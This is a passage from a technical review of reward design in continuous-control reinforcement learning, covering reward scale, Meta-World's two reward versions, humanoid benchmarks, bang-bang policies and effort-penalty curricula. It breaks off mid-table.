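A common maximum keeps values from becoming too large, but rewards can still differ greatly in size during training. After 100 million steps, A3C averaged 951.6 on cart-pole balance and 1.0 on the humanoid's run task. These scores correspond to average rewards of about 0.95 and 0.001, and so to discounted values of roughly 95 and 0.1. D4PG's grid could represent a value of 0.1 with a probability of one thirtieth on 3 and the rest on 0.

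### How the size of the reward affects training

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the critic's targets 10 times as large. The critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the target. At the same relative accuracy, this squared error becomes 100 times as large, and the gradient used to correct the estimate becomes 10 times as large. A learning rate that worked before may then cause the critic to overshoot.

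Some optimisers, including the one that Tassa and colleagues used for DDPG, largely cancel the size of the gradient. If rewards are 10 times larger, the critic's updates stay about the same size, but its output must change 10 times as much. In SAC, the size of the reward also determines its weight relative to the entropy term, which favours random actions. If rewards are small, this term may influence the agent's behaviour more than the task does.

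Researchers had these problems on the Gym tasks before the Control Suite came out, and several trained DDPG on rewards multiplied by 0.1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested a range of multipliers with five random seeds each. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect of reward scaling was inconsistent across environments and changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They also noted that rewards in Gym's HumanoidStandup task can reach the millions.

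Papers disagreed about the best reward multiplier even for a single task. Two had reported 0.1 as the best value for DDPG on HalfCheetah, but *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) later found much higher returns with no scaling. The best value may therefore depend on implementation details as well as the task, which would make it hard to copy from another paper.

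*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests A2C, the algorithm that A3C runs with several parallel workers, on a toy problem. Over 20 runs of 5,000 steps, performance fell quickly when the reward scale was much smaller or larger than 1. Tuning the learning rate for each scale could solve the toy problem, but the paper argues that this isn't enough for larger problems.

Adding a constant c to every reward can harm training even more. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it raises every value by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, adding 100 raises all values by 10,000, and the critic has to learn the small differences between actions on top of that offset. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested this change with DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on MuJoCo tasks. Nearly every combination of task and algorithm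 failed catastrophically.

The Control Suite rules out an offset of that size, but a mild version of the problem remains. A walker that runs perfectly has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If one clumsy step lowers its reward by 0.1 and has no later effect, the value falls by only 0.1%, and the critic has to estimate values precisely enough to capture that difference.

The same study found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt all four algorithms. Even with bounded rewards, this change raises the limit on values tenfold. It also makes the agent plan much further ahead, so larger values may only partly explain the poorer results.

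### Agents that rescale rewards themselves

Newer agents often adjust the scale during training. Kim and colleagues gave FlashSAC a critic with a fixed grid of values, like D4PG's, and fit the rewards to the grid instead of choosing a new grid for each benchmark. FlashSAC divides each reward by

max(√(σ² + ε), G / G_max),

where σ² is a running estimate of the variance of the discounted returns, ε is a small constant, G is the largest return so far in absolute value, and G_max is the upper end of the grid. If every reward were four times as large, σ and G would also be four times as large. The divisor would grow by nearly the same factor, and the critic would learn from almost the same numbers as before.

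Dividing all the rewards by the same number corrects their scale but doesn't remove a constant offset. If returns ranged from 10,000 to 10,100 instead of from 0 to 100, they would still differ by at most 1% of the largest return after the division.

With this method, Kim and colleagues used one configuration for 40 tasks from Gym, the Control Suite and two other benchmarks, with only minor adjustments for each benchmark's conventions. FlashSAC outperformed the other algorithms they tested, so nearly the same settings can work on many tasks without a shared reward scale. It is unclear how much the rescaling contributed, because their tests of individual components added it together with the grid-based critic and used four robot tasks from IsaacLab.

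Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, give a more direct comparison between bounded and unbounded rewards. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses one set of hyperparameters for many kinds of task. They added several of its techniques to PPO, including these three:

- Symlog replaces a return x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1). A return of 100 becomes 4.6 and a return of a million becomes 13.8.
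- Twohot encoding represents a value by weights on two neighbouring points of a grid, as in the example of 100 between 99 and 102.
- Percentile scaling divides PPO's estimates of how much better one action is than another by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, if that gap exceeds 1.

"Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks" adds techniques from the DreamerV3 agent to PPO. It tests them on 35 Control Suite tasks, which share a reward scale, and on 57 Atari games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million. Researchers usually clip Atari rewards to between -1 and 1. Without clipping, the added techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO achieves with it. On the Control Suite, PPO did worse with all the techniques than without them. Added one at a time, they made no difference or lowered the scores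 slightly, with symlog and twohot encoding among the worse ones.

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the techniques work by normalising returns and help little when returns are already in a reasonable range. The choice of grid may also partly explain the results. For the Control Suite, they used 255 grid points from −1,000 to 1,000, spaced about 8 apart. If the discount factor was 0.99, the possible returns would have covered only a twentieth of that range. They suggest that using one range for a whole set of tasks may have limited the performance of twohot encoding.

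Clipping can bound an Atari game's existing rewards, but clipping Walker2d's rewards at 1 would leave almost no incentive to run. A walker that stands still at half torque already earns 0.9985 per step, so running could add at most 0.0015. The Control Suite's designers avoid this by choosing a target speed and scaling the reward to it, which requires knowledge of the task.

### Meta-World's two rewards

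A common reward scale may matter more when one agent learns many tasks at once, because the same critic has to predict values for all of them. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Yu and colleagues warn that different reward scales can make an agent favour the tasks with the largest rewards.

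Meta-World has had two sets of rewards. In the older version, the reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal starts slightly below 0 and reaches about 1,200 per step on success. In the newer version, it runs from 0 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's values can reach about 120,000 in the older version and 1,000 in the newer one. If one critic had to predict both, a 1% error at these limits would be 1,200 for the older version and 10 for the newer one, and the first error would add 14,400 times as much to a squared-error loss.

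The newer rewards closely resemble the Control Suite's. They use a tolerance function with the long-tailed curve and a value at margin of 0.1. In the reaching task, the hand gets the full 10 points within 5 centimetres of the target. The margin equals the hand's starting distance, so the hand never begins on the nearly flat part of the curve. A hand that starts 30 centimetres away earns 1.4 points at the start and 5 points at 15 centimetres.

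For harder tasks, the designers combine scores with the Hamacher product,

ab / (a + b − ab),

which is gentler than an ordinary product. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.33 instead of 0.25, and two scores of 0.1 give 0.053 instead of 0.01. If either score is 0, the result is still 0.

In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithms with both versions of the reward, using ten random seeds. Each agent learned either 10 or 50 tasks together, with a label identifying the current task. They measured the success rate over 50 evaluation episodes per task, so that agents trained on different rewards could be compared fairly. The table gives the success rates in per cent for three methods that share parts of a neural network between tasks: Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE.

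| Method | 10 tasks, older reward | 10 tasks, newer reward | 50 tasks, older reward | 50 tasks, newer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Every method did better with the newer reward, and PaCo improved by 47 points on 10 tasks and by 40 points on 50 tasks. McLean and colleagues write that the gap between the two rewards is even larger with 50 tasks, but for these three methods it is smaller. The size of MOORE's gain on 50 tasks is uncertain because another table in the paper lists its score with the newer reward as 72.0.

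The choice of reward had already distorted published comparisons. In earlier results, MOORE scored 88.7% on 10 tasks and Soft Modularization scored 71.8%, but MOORE used the newer reward and Soft Modularization the older one. When both used the newer reward, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead. The library now lets users choose either version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page.

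McLean and colleagues think the newer reward helps because the critic can model the values more accurately. They point out that the critic's loss, the error it is trained to reduce, was much lower with the newer reward for a multi-task version of SAC. But the loss depends on the scale of the values. With rewards 120 times smaller, a squared error would fall by a factor of 14,400 even if the critic were no more accurate in relative terms. The higher success rate is better evidence that the newer reward helps, although it doesn't show that the critic is the reason.

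### Scale or shape

The newer rewards differ from the older ones in more than scale. The designers derived all the older rewards from a single reward for picking up an object, moving it over a wall and placing it at a goal, by removing the steps that each task didn't need. Dividing these rewards by 120 wouldn't have fixed all of them because, according to the appendix of *Meta-World+*, agents could maximise some of them without achieving a high success rate.

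The appendix lists four aims for the newer rewards. PPO should be able to learn each task within 20 million steps, the reward shouldn't require unnecessary arm movements, reward scales should differ as little as possible between tasks, and the reward should depend only on the current state. The older reward also depended on whether the gripper had already closed. With the newer rewards, PPO succeeded roughly 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Since the designers aimed to make the tasks learnable, some of the gains in the table probably come from better guidance.

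McLean and colleagues tested two meta-learning methods, which train an agent to adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks, on five tasks that the agents hadn't trained on. For MAML, the choice of reward made no statistically significant difference. For RL², the older reward lowered performance sharply, probably because this method feeds the raw rewards back into the network as an input. Both methods estimate values by fitting a linear function to the latest data, so large rewards don't disturb these estimates as they can disturb those of a neural-network critic.

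If the newer reward helped mainly by giving better guidance, MAML should have benefited too. The lack of a clear benefit suggests that scale was the main advantage, but only weakly, because success rates on the new tasks were modest with either reward and could have hidden a difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the scale of each reward without changing its shape. They could train the multi-task methods on the older reward divided by a constant for each task, and on the newer reward multiplied by a different constant for each task.

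The appendix also suggests that a maximum reward of 1 isn't always best for training. The designers built scores between 0 and 1, then multiplied them by 10, and report that this "performed significantly better" than a maximum of 1. Researchers can also multiply Control Suite rewards by 10 inside an agent and still report returns out of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the critic's values could then reach 1,000, so D4PG would need a wider grid.

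## Where learning stalls, and what has helped

A common reward scale keeps the critic's targets to a manageable size, but an agent also needs the reward to rise when its behavior improves. A bounded reward can fail to rise when the body is far from the target, when one factor in a product is close to 0, or when the body has already met the target.

### A humanoid on the floor

The suite's humanoid gets the full height score when its head is at least 1.4 metres up. The margin is a quarter of that, or 0.35 metres, in the code that ManiSkill adapted from dm_control. Suppose the humanoid is lying down with its head 0.2 metres above the floor. The head is 1.2 metres too low, which is 3.43 margins, so the Gaussian score is

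0.1^(3.43²) = 0.1^11.76 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 2 in a trillion. The long-tailed curve with the same margin would give 1 / (1 + 9 × 11.76), or 0.009. The next table adds a Gaussian with a margin three times as wide.

| Head height | Gaussian, margin 0.35 m | Long-tailed, margin 0.35 m | Gaussian, margin 1.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.017 | 0.18 |
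| 0.8 m | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.47 |
| 1.05 m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 m | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1.4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A humanoid probably has to raise its head from 0.2 to 0.5 metres before it can stand. If height were the whole reward and the humanoid kept its head at 0.5 metres instead of 0.2 for a full episode, it would gain 0.0002 points with the suite's curve, 7 with the long-tailed curve and 135 with the wider Gaussian.

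Scaling up the reward doesn't solve this. Multiplying it by 10, as Meta-World's designers did, raises a reward of 2 trillionths to 20 trillionths, but also makes the reward for standing 10 times larger. FlashSAC's automatic rescaling has a similar limit. Its divisor can't fall below a fixed fraction of the largest return so far, so once the agent has stood briefly, the rewards it gets on the floor stay tiny.

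Some agents learn to stand anyway. D4PG, for example, averaged 946.5 on the stand task after 100 million steps. They may not have to begin from the floor. ManiSkill's file contains unused "hard" versions of the tasks, in which the humanoid starts in a random orientation with its torso 1.5 metres up. If the suite's own episodes start similarly, the head is sometimes high enough in the first few steps to earn a noticeable reward. An agent could first learn to keep its head up for longer, and later learn to get up.

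### One factor close to 0

A longer tail would restore only some of the guidance, because the humanoid's reward multiplies the height score by the others. A humanoid lying with its torso horizontal has an upright score of 0.53. If it raised its torso to vertical while its head stayed at 0.2 metres, the product of its height and upright scores would rise from 0.005 to 0.009 under the long-tailed curve, adding about 4 points over an episode. If the two scores were averaged instead, the same change would add 237 points.

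The reward for the hopper's hop task is the product of a height term and a forward-speed term, so the agent needs both in the same step. This can hold back an agent that has mastered neither. Suppose an untrained hopper meets the height requirement in 5% of steps and moves forward in 20%. If the two are unrelated, it earns any reward in only 1% of steps.

In the 2018 results, A3C averaged 27.9 on the hopper's stand task and 0.5 on the hop task after 100 million steps. It rarely had the hopper standing, so it had little chance to learn that forward speed increases the reward. D4PG averaged 954.4 on standing and 560.4 on hopping. Both agents had the same hop reward, but it gives a useful signal to an agent that can stand well.

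### Above the target

On the humanoid's walk task, an agent that reaches 1 metre per second earns no extra reward for going faster. This is a failure only if the designer set the target too low, in which case changing the agent cannot fix it.

On the hardest tasks, agents have usually stalled well short of the target. D4PG's best published mean on the humanoid's run task in 2018 was 643.1, after 24 hours of training. A humanoid with perfect posture and no deduction for effort would earn that score at about 5.7 metres per second, while the target speed is 10.

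### Smooth and sparse versions of a task

The three tasks with both a smooth and a sparse version give a rough idea of how much intermediate rewards help. The table shows the mean scores from Tassa and colleagues.

| Task and agent | Smooth, 100 million steps | Sparse, 100 million steps | Smooth, 24 hours | Sparse, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balance, A3C | 951.6 | 857.4 | 999.0 | 999.7 |
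| Cart-pole balance, DDPG | 917.4 | 878.5 | 980.2 | 998.4 |
| Cart-pole balance, D4PG | 966.9 | 1,000.0 | 982.7 | 999.7 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, A3C | 558.4 | 179.8 | 881.4 | 752.5 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, DDPG | 521.7 | 4.5 | 855.6 | 591.1 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, D4PG | 845.5 | 808.4 | 836.1 | 814.6 |
| Acrobot swing-up, A3C | 41.9 | 0.2 | 64.7 | 0.3 |
| Acrobot swing-up, DDPG | 15.4 | 1.0 | 149.8 | 8.5 |
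| Acrobot swing-up, D4PG | 297.6 | 198.7 | 531.1 | 415.9 |

Each pair uses two different rewards, so the difference between the scores doesn't directly measure a difference in skill. On cart-pole balance, D4PG scores higher on the sparse version, which gives the full reward anywhere in the goal region. The smooth version of swing-up can also reward positions outside the goal region, so a policy that never balances the pole may still collect points. A better comparison would train one agent on each version and score both with the sparse reward.

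The change in scoring is still unlikely to explain DDPG's 4.5 on sparse cart-pole swing-up. That score means the pole spent fewer than 5 of the 1,000 steps in the goal region on average. D4PG scored only 37 points less on the sparse version than on the smooth one, and the same gap on the acrobot was 99 points.

After 24 hours of training, DDPG reached 591.1 on sparse cart-pole swing-up. The generally higher scores in this evaluation suggest that its runs were longer than those in the other one. If so, the lack of intermediate rewards delayed DDPG on this task but didn't stop it from learning. On the sparse acrobot task, A3C and DDPG stayed below 10 in both evaluations.

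A smooth reward can still be hard to learn from if its curve is flat where the agent spends its time. On the humanoid's run task, A3C averaged 1.0 in both evaluations, which a humanoid standing still would earn in six steps. DDPG and D4PG store their experience and train on it repeatedly, so one lucky moment can contribute to many updates, while A3C uses each step once. This may explain part of the gap between A3C and the other two, although the algorithms differ in other ways.

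### Humanoid and dog results since 2018

The humanoid's scores after 100 million steps show how much depends on the agent when the reward stays the same:

| Task | A3C | DDPG | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 6.0 | 642.6 | 946.5 |
| Humanoid walk | 1.6 | 654.2 | 931.4 |
| Humanoid run | 1.0 | 167.9 | 463.6 |

Besides using parallel actors and a distributional critic, D4PG differs from DDPG by including five steps of reward in each learning target, so a rare reward affects the value estimates of earlier states sooner. It also samples some stored experiences more often than others. Tassa and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so the results don't show which one helped most on the humanoid.

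The agent's observations also affect learning. When D4PG learned from camera images instead of positions and velocities, its mean on the run task was 1.4. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap for SAC on the walker's walk task. After 1,000 episodes, SAC scored 974 from positions and velocities but only 33 from images. On smooth cart-pole swing-up, it scored 860 from positions and velocities after 2,000 episodes, or about 2 million steps. DDPG had needed far more experience to reach a similar score in 2018.

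By 2026, researchers were testing agents on the humanoid and dog after much less experience. Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for 1 million steps on the humanoid's stand, walk and run tasks and the dog's stand, walk, trot and run tasks. ManiSkill's port of the humanoid runs at 40 steps per simulated second. At that rate, 1 million steps is about 7 hours of movement, compared with about 29 days for the 100 million steps used in 2018.

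Kim and colleagues report that FlashSAC outperformed PPO and four more recent algorithms on their Control Suite tasks, even though PPO had 4 million steps. They show learning curves but no table of final scores. On the humanoid's walk task, FlashSAC and WarpSAC with small networks differed by almost 300 points, which suggests that even recent agents can differ widely on the same reward.

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called AMDP on the same seven humanoid and dog tasks. AMDP uses a diffusion policy, which starts from a fixed value and turns it into an action through a series of small random steps. It can represent several very different ways of acting in the same state, whereas an ordinary Gaussian policy spreads its choices around a single action.

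Over ten seeds, AMDP matched DIME, a diffusion agent from 2025, and learned slightly faster on the dog. Its clearest gain was in computing time. In a separate cart-pole test with 16 steps to generate each action, AMDP's network updates took about a tenth as long as updates with the type of objective DIME uses.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Thilges and colleagues describe changes to the suite's reward formulas. Most of the progress on the humanoid since 2018 therefore probably comes from better agents and more computation per step, although changes in the simulator could also have contributed. FlashSAC makes one update per step from 512 stored examples, using networks with 2.5 million parameters. DDPG used 64 examples and much smaller networks, and Tassa and colleagues made no special effort to learn as much as possible from each step. The dog has no 2018 scores for comparison.

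The effects of the agent and the reward are harder to separate when researchers tune both. Kim and colleagues also trained a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk on flat ground, which took about 20 minutes with FlashSAC and about 3 hours with PPO. They describe the reward coefficients as identical in the main text but list different weights for the two algorithms in the appendix. The penalty on abrupt changes of action is 50 times larger for FlashSAC, and only PPO has a termination penalty. Some of the difference in training time could therefore come from the rewards.

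### HumanoidBench

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the suite's tolerance function to a more complex body, a Unitree H1 robot with two dexterous hands and 61 actions. The benchmark has 12 locomotion tasks and 15 manipulation tasks. The standard head height is 1.65 metres, and the margin is again a quarter of that. In the locomotion tasks the robot starts upright, and most of them end early if it falls, so the agent has little need to learn from the flat part of the curve.

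Kim and colleagues list the scores of random actions on 14 of these tasks, using a version of the robot without controllable hands. Four of them show how much an untrained robot earns under different reward formulas:

| Task | How the reward combines posture and speed | Score of random actions | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Product | 2.38 | 700 |
| Run | Product | 2.02 | 700 |
| Walk between poles | Average, cut to a tenth during a collision | 20.09 | 700 |
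| Crawl through a tunnel | Weighted average, with 0 outside the tunnel | 272.66 | 700 |

The pole task ends when the robot's pelvis drops below 0.6 metres, while the walk task allows it to sink to 0.2 metres. Random actions still earn more than eight times as much reward on the pole task, because its reward is an average that gives credit for good posture even without speed. The crawl task has further advantages, with a lower target height, a height margin of 1 metre and no fall rule. These scores show that an untrained agent earns more reward with averages and wide margins, but not that it learns faster.

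The original experiments gave each algorithm about 48 hours per task. This was enough for about 2 million steps with TD-MPC2 and 10 million with DreamerV3, both of which learn a model of the environment. All the algorithms stayed below the success threshold on most tasks.

Sferrazza and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large number of actions and observations. To test the explanation, they removed the robot's hands for the walking task, and performance improved greatly. They got almost the same improvement by leaving the hands attached but fixing their motors, which reduced the number of actions from 61 to 19. The reward formula hadn't changed, so the number of actions was a larger obstacle here than the shape of the reward.

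The hurdle task produced a different failure, in which the robot learned to run at the right speed but didn't learn to jump. It settled into poses that kept it stable when it hit a hurdle. The task's reward multiplies posture, effort and speed scores and cuts the result to a tenth while the robot is in a collision. Sferrazza and colleagues note that in earlier work, the forward reward in Gym's Walker2d had been enough to teach a walker to jump. Walker2d's body is much simpler, so the contrast doesn't show that a summed reward like Walker2d's would have helped the robot.

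Weighted averages can also leave an agent stuck partway through a task. In the door task, turning the handle contributes at most 5% of the reward and opening the door 45%. The robot learned to turn the handle but had trouble pulling the door open, because it had to move its whole body backwards.

Later agents have done better. After 1 million steps, FlashSAC outperformed its competitors on the 14 tasks without hand control. Thilges and colleagues trained AMDP on HumanoidBench with many simulations running in parallel, and it beat the other agents they tested by a wide margin. Like the comparisons on the suite's humanoid, these change the agent but keep the task's reward the same.

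### Wider margins and longer tails

As on the walker, a wider height margin gives the humanoid more reward for crouching. With a Gaussian margin of 1.05 metres, a head at 0.8 metres earns nearly half the height score. The long-tailed curve gives only 0.036 at that height, and it gives less reward than the suite's Gaussian when the head is at 1.2 metres. However, it provides weaker guidance than the wider Gaussian when the humanoid is on the floor.

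None of the experiments above changes only the margin or only the curve on the suite's humanoid, so the case for either remedy rests mainly on these calculations. Meta-World's newer rewards gave better results, but they also differ from the older ones in scale and structure, so those results don't isolate the effect of the long-tailed curve.

Designers could also begin with a wide margin and narrow it during training. They would then need to evaluate the agent with a fixed margin, because otherwise the same behaviour would earn different scores at different stages.

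### Starting closer to the goal

In the suite's manipulator tasks, an arm has to bring an object to a target. In 10% of episodes, the object starts in the gripper or at the target, so the agent can receive reward before it has learned to pick anything up.

Even so, only D4PG learned the ball-carrying task within 100 million steps, while DDPG averaged 0.6 and A3C 0.4. If the evaluation episodes used the same mix of starts, DDPG averaged at most 6 points in favourable episodes, so it apparently couldn't even keep the ball at the target. Favourable starts were not enough for two of the three agents, and without a version of the task that omits them, the results don't show whether D4PG needed them.

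ManiSkill's humanoid starts upright, with its torso at 1.3 metres and slight variations in its joint angles, so no episode begins on the flat part of the height reward curve. But combined with ManiSkill's fall rule, this start means the agent never has to learn to get up.

### Exploration and pretrained skills

An agent explores by adding random variation to its actions. If the variation is independent at each step, the resulting pushes tend to cancel out. Over 16 steps, independent pushes of typical size σ add up to about 4σ, while a push of size σ held for all 16 steps adds up to 16σ. A sustained push is more likely to swing a pole or shift a heavy body far enough to reach a reward.

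FlashSAC uses this idea by drawing a random variation and holding it for k steps, where the probability of k is proportional to 1/k² and k is at most 16. About 60% of the variations last a single step, and a few last much longer. When Kim and colleagues switched off the repetition, training was slower and overall scores were lower. They ran this test on four IsaacLab tasks, two with robot hands and two with a walking humanoid, so the effect of repetition on the Control Suite's tasks remains uncertain.

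The 2018 results suggest that sustained variation in actions is not enough to find a sparse reward, and not always necessary. DDPG already used noise that was correlated over time, yet it did far worse on sparse cart-pole swing-up than D4PG, which used ordinary Gaussian noise. D4PG's 32 actors used noise levels from 1/32 to 1, so some stayed close to the current policy while others acted almost at random. This variety may have helped D4PG find the goal, as may its other changes to DDPG.

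Agents can also start from a skill they have already learned. Sferrazza and colleagues trained a policy to reach points with one hand, using 2 billion steps in 32,768 parallel simulations. A second policy then learned to push a box by giving the first policy target positions for the hand. This approach achieved very high success rates and clearly outperformed agents that learned the whole task at once. It helped less when the robot had to lift a package, because the pretrained policy had not been trained to lift. The comparison also excludes pretraining time, which was 36 hours for the one-handed policy.

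### No direct comparison with summed rewards

None of the experiments above trains the same body with a tolerance-based reward and a summed reward, changing only the reward. ManiSkill's run task uses a summed reward and comes close to providing this comparison with the suite, but its starting positions and fall rule also differ, and its code comes without training results. HumanoidBench uses both types of reward on one robot, but for different tasks. Its reaching task adds terms for staying upright, being near the target and touching it, while its walking task multiplies scores.

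A direct test could train two groups of the same agent on the suite's humanoid, with the same starting positions and episode length. One group would train on the existing product of reward terms and the other on a weighted sum of head height, uprightness, speed and effort, with typical returns scaled to a similar size. Researchers could then score both groups by a measure that neither reward uses, such as the distance covered while the head stays above 1.4 metres. Repeating the test with an older agent such as DDPG and a newer one such as FlashSAC would show whether better agents have made the choice of reward less important.

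## Checking the behaviour behind a high score

An agent can earn nearly the full reward in a Control Suite task with a gait that most people wouldn't call walking, because the reward depends on only a few quantities, such as height, tilt and speed. The suite's developers tried to rule out unintended solutions before the release, but anyone who trains a new agent still has to watch how it behaves.

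### How the developers tested their tasks

Tassa and colleagues warn that designers can easily write a task that agents solve with a very different strategy than expected, which they call a "cheat". People had spent more than ten person-years testing the Atari games used as a benchmark, but the developers couldn't test the Control Suite this way. To play the humanoid, a person would have to choose 21 torques at every step. In 2018, Tassa and colleagues wrote that humans can't solve continuous control tasks, but DeepMind's 2020 paper limits the claim to many of these tasks and to standard input devices.

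The developers tested each task with learning agents and revised it until they were satisfied that the physics was stable, that agents couldn't exploit it, and that at least one agent solved the task correctly. They put tasks that no agent had solved into a set of extras, which includes inserting a peg into a slot.

A high return doesn't show that a solution is correct, because a successful cheat also earns one. In their account, the developers don't explain how they judged correctness, but they probably watched the agents move. The dm_control package has a viewer that plays back a policy and lets the user push the body with a mouse. DeepMind says this kind of visual debugging is often critical when an agent finds an exploit in the physics. Another option changes the model's colours in proportion to the reward, so the user can see which movements earn it.

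This procedure can find only the cheats that the test agents discover. A3C scored almost nothing on the humanoid's run task, so it could not reveal shortcuts that require the body to stay upright first. The procedure can also miss rare cheats by chance. If a cheat appears in one training run out of 100, then 15 runs, the number of seeds in DDPG's benchmark, would miss it 86% of the time.

The rule also requires only one agent to solve the task correctly, so a later agent could still solve it another way. Fixing the reward at that point would make old and new scores incomparable, which is why DeepMind asks users not to modify the suite's domains.

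### What the rewards leave open

Some odd behaviour is allowed by the task. The humanoid's reward depends on horizontal speed in any direction, and Tassa and colleagues list running backwards or sideways as possible solutions. They allowed this deliberately so that researchers could study how agents explore local optima, which are solutions that small changes can't improve. Running backwards is therefore a valid solution, but a poor result for anyone who wants the humanoid to run like a person.

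The rewards also do little to specify how the legs should move. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for Digit, a two-legged robot. When they rewarded it only for matching the commanded velocities and orientation, it learned to hop with both feet. Several changes produced walking, including a reward for the height of the robot's base. The most reliable was a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground at some point in the last 0.2 seconds.

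The reward for the Control Suite's walker includes a height score but no term for its feet. The height score stays at its maximum above 1.2 metres, so a walker that hopped at the target speed with its torso upright and high enough would earn the full reward. Van Marum and colleagues' result suggests that the height score makes hopping less likely, but they used a different robot and reward.

Most of the tasks also leave effort open, so a walker above its target speed gains nothing by using less torque.

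### Policies that use only full torque

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) tested how much fine control the suite's tasks require. It replaced the usual Gaussian policy, which can choose any torque between −1 and 1, with one that can choose only −1 or 1, which engineers call bang-bang control. This leaves 64 possible combinations of torques for the walker's six joints.

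They made this change in PPO, SAC, MPO (another actor-critic algorithm) and DreamerV2 (a predecessor of DreamerV3). They trained each algorithm with four seeds on eight tasks: two cart-pole swing-ups, finger spin, and locomotion tasks for the cheetah, walker, quadruped, humanoid and dog. DreamerV2 learned from images. The restricted policies generally performed as well as the Gaussian ones. Seyde and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final scores, so it is hard to say how large the remaining differences are.

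There were exceptions. On smooth cart-pole swing-up, one of only two of the eight tasks that penalise effort, the restricted policies raised and balanced the pole but kept applying full force while holding it up, which lowered their reward. SAC did worse with extreme actions on both cart-pole tasks, as did DreamerV2 on finger spin.

The Gaussian policies had often learned to use extreme actions even though they could choose intermediate ones. Seyde and colleagues sorted MPO's actions over 1,000 steps into 11 bins and found them concentrated at the ends of the range for the finger, walker and quadruped. They also trained policies to imitate a trained Gaussian agent, and a policy restricted to extreme actions did about as well as an unrestricted one on every task except the humanoid's.

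Optimal control theory offers an explanation. Let k be the future benefit of slightly more torque at one joint. In a simplified model where the torque a affects the motion linearly, the best torque maximises

k × a − cost(a).

The best choice depends on the cost:

- With no cost, the best torque is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative, however small k is.
- With a cost of |a|, the best torque is 0 when k is between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
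- With a cost of a², the best torque is k/2, up to the limits of −1 and 1.

Gym's Walker2d penalises squared torque, but with a weight of only 0.001. By the same calculation, the best torque is k/0.002, so full torque is best whenever k exceeds 0.002. A summed reward with such a small penalty may therefore do little to prevent extreme actions.

When k is 0, the model without a cost doesn't determine the torque. This can happen on the flat part of a bounded reward, where several torques keep the walker above its target speed and earn the same reward of 1 per step.

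Abrupt switching can wear out a real robot, but the simulated bodies tolerated it. The two kinds of policy were about equally robust to changes in mass and friction and to noisy, delayed or missing sensor readings. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body's dynamics smooth the jumps in torque.

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) went further by training only a critic and choosing the action with the highest estimated value. With two torques per joint, the dog's 38 joints have about 275 billion combinations, too many to compare. The critic therefore scores the two choices for each joint separately and averages the scores of the chosen actions, which requires only 76 outputs. The paper reports performance competitive with D4PG and other leading agents on tasks with up to 38 action dimensions. A high score on these tasks is thus weak evidence that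 an agent can control a body smoothly.

### What happens when a designer adds a penalty

An effort penalty, which seems the obvious remedy, can stop an agent from learning the task. In their 2021 experiments, Seyde and colleagues subtracted half of the average squared action from the reward. On sparse versions of the cart-pole and walker tasks, the Gaussian policies then learned to do almost nothing, for a return of about 0. The bang-bang policies still solved these tasks. Their penalty was 0.5 at every step whichever actions they chose, so they could not reduce it by keeping still.

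With the ordinary rewards, penalties on large and abrupt actions made the quadruped's movements gentler and smoother, but its robustness improved only slightly and its score on the original reward fell.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, introduced the penalty later in training. Their two-stage curriculum first trains an agent on the task reward alone. When the average task reward stops rising, and is at least 1.5 times what random actions earn, the second stage begins. Over the next 200,000 steps, the weight w in

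(1 − w) × task reward + w × effort term

rises from 0 to its final value, which was 0.5 for the Control Suite. The agent stores both terms for every past step, so it can recompute the reward as w changes and keep learning from old experience.

They tested the method with TD3 and SAC on 12 Control Suite tasks, using 2 million steps and three seeds. Agents in the comparison group trained on the combined reward from the start. On average across the tasks and both algorithms, the curriculum raised the task reward from 0.419 to 0.594 per step and the combined reward from 0.637 to 0.690. The table gives the combined reward for five tasks.

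| Task | TD3, from the start | TD3, curriculum | SAC, from the start | SAC, curriculum |
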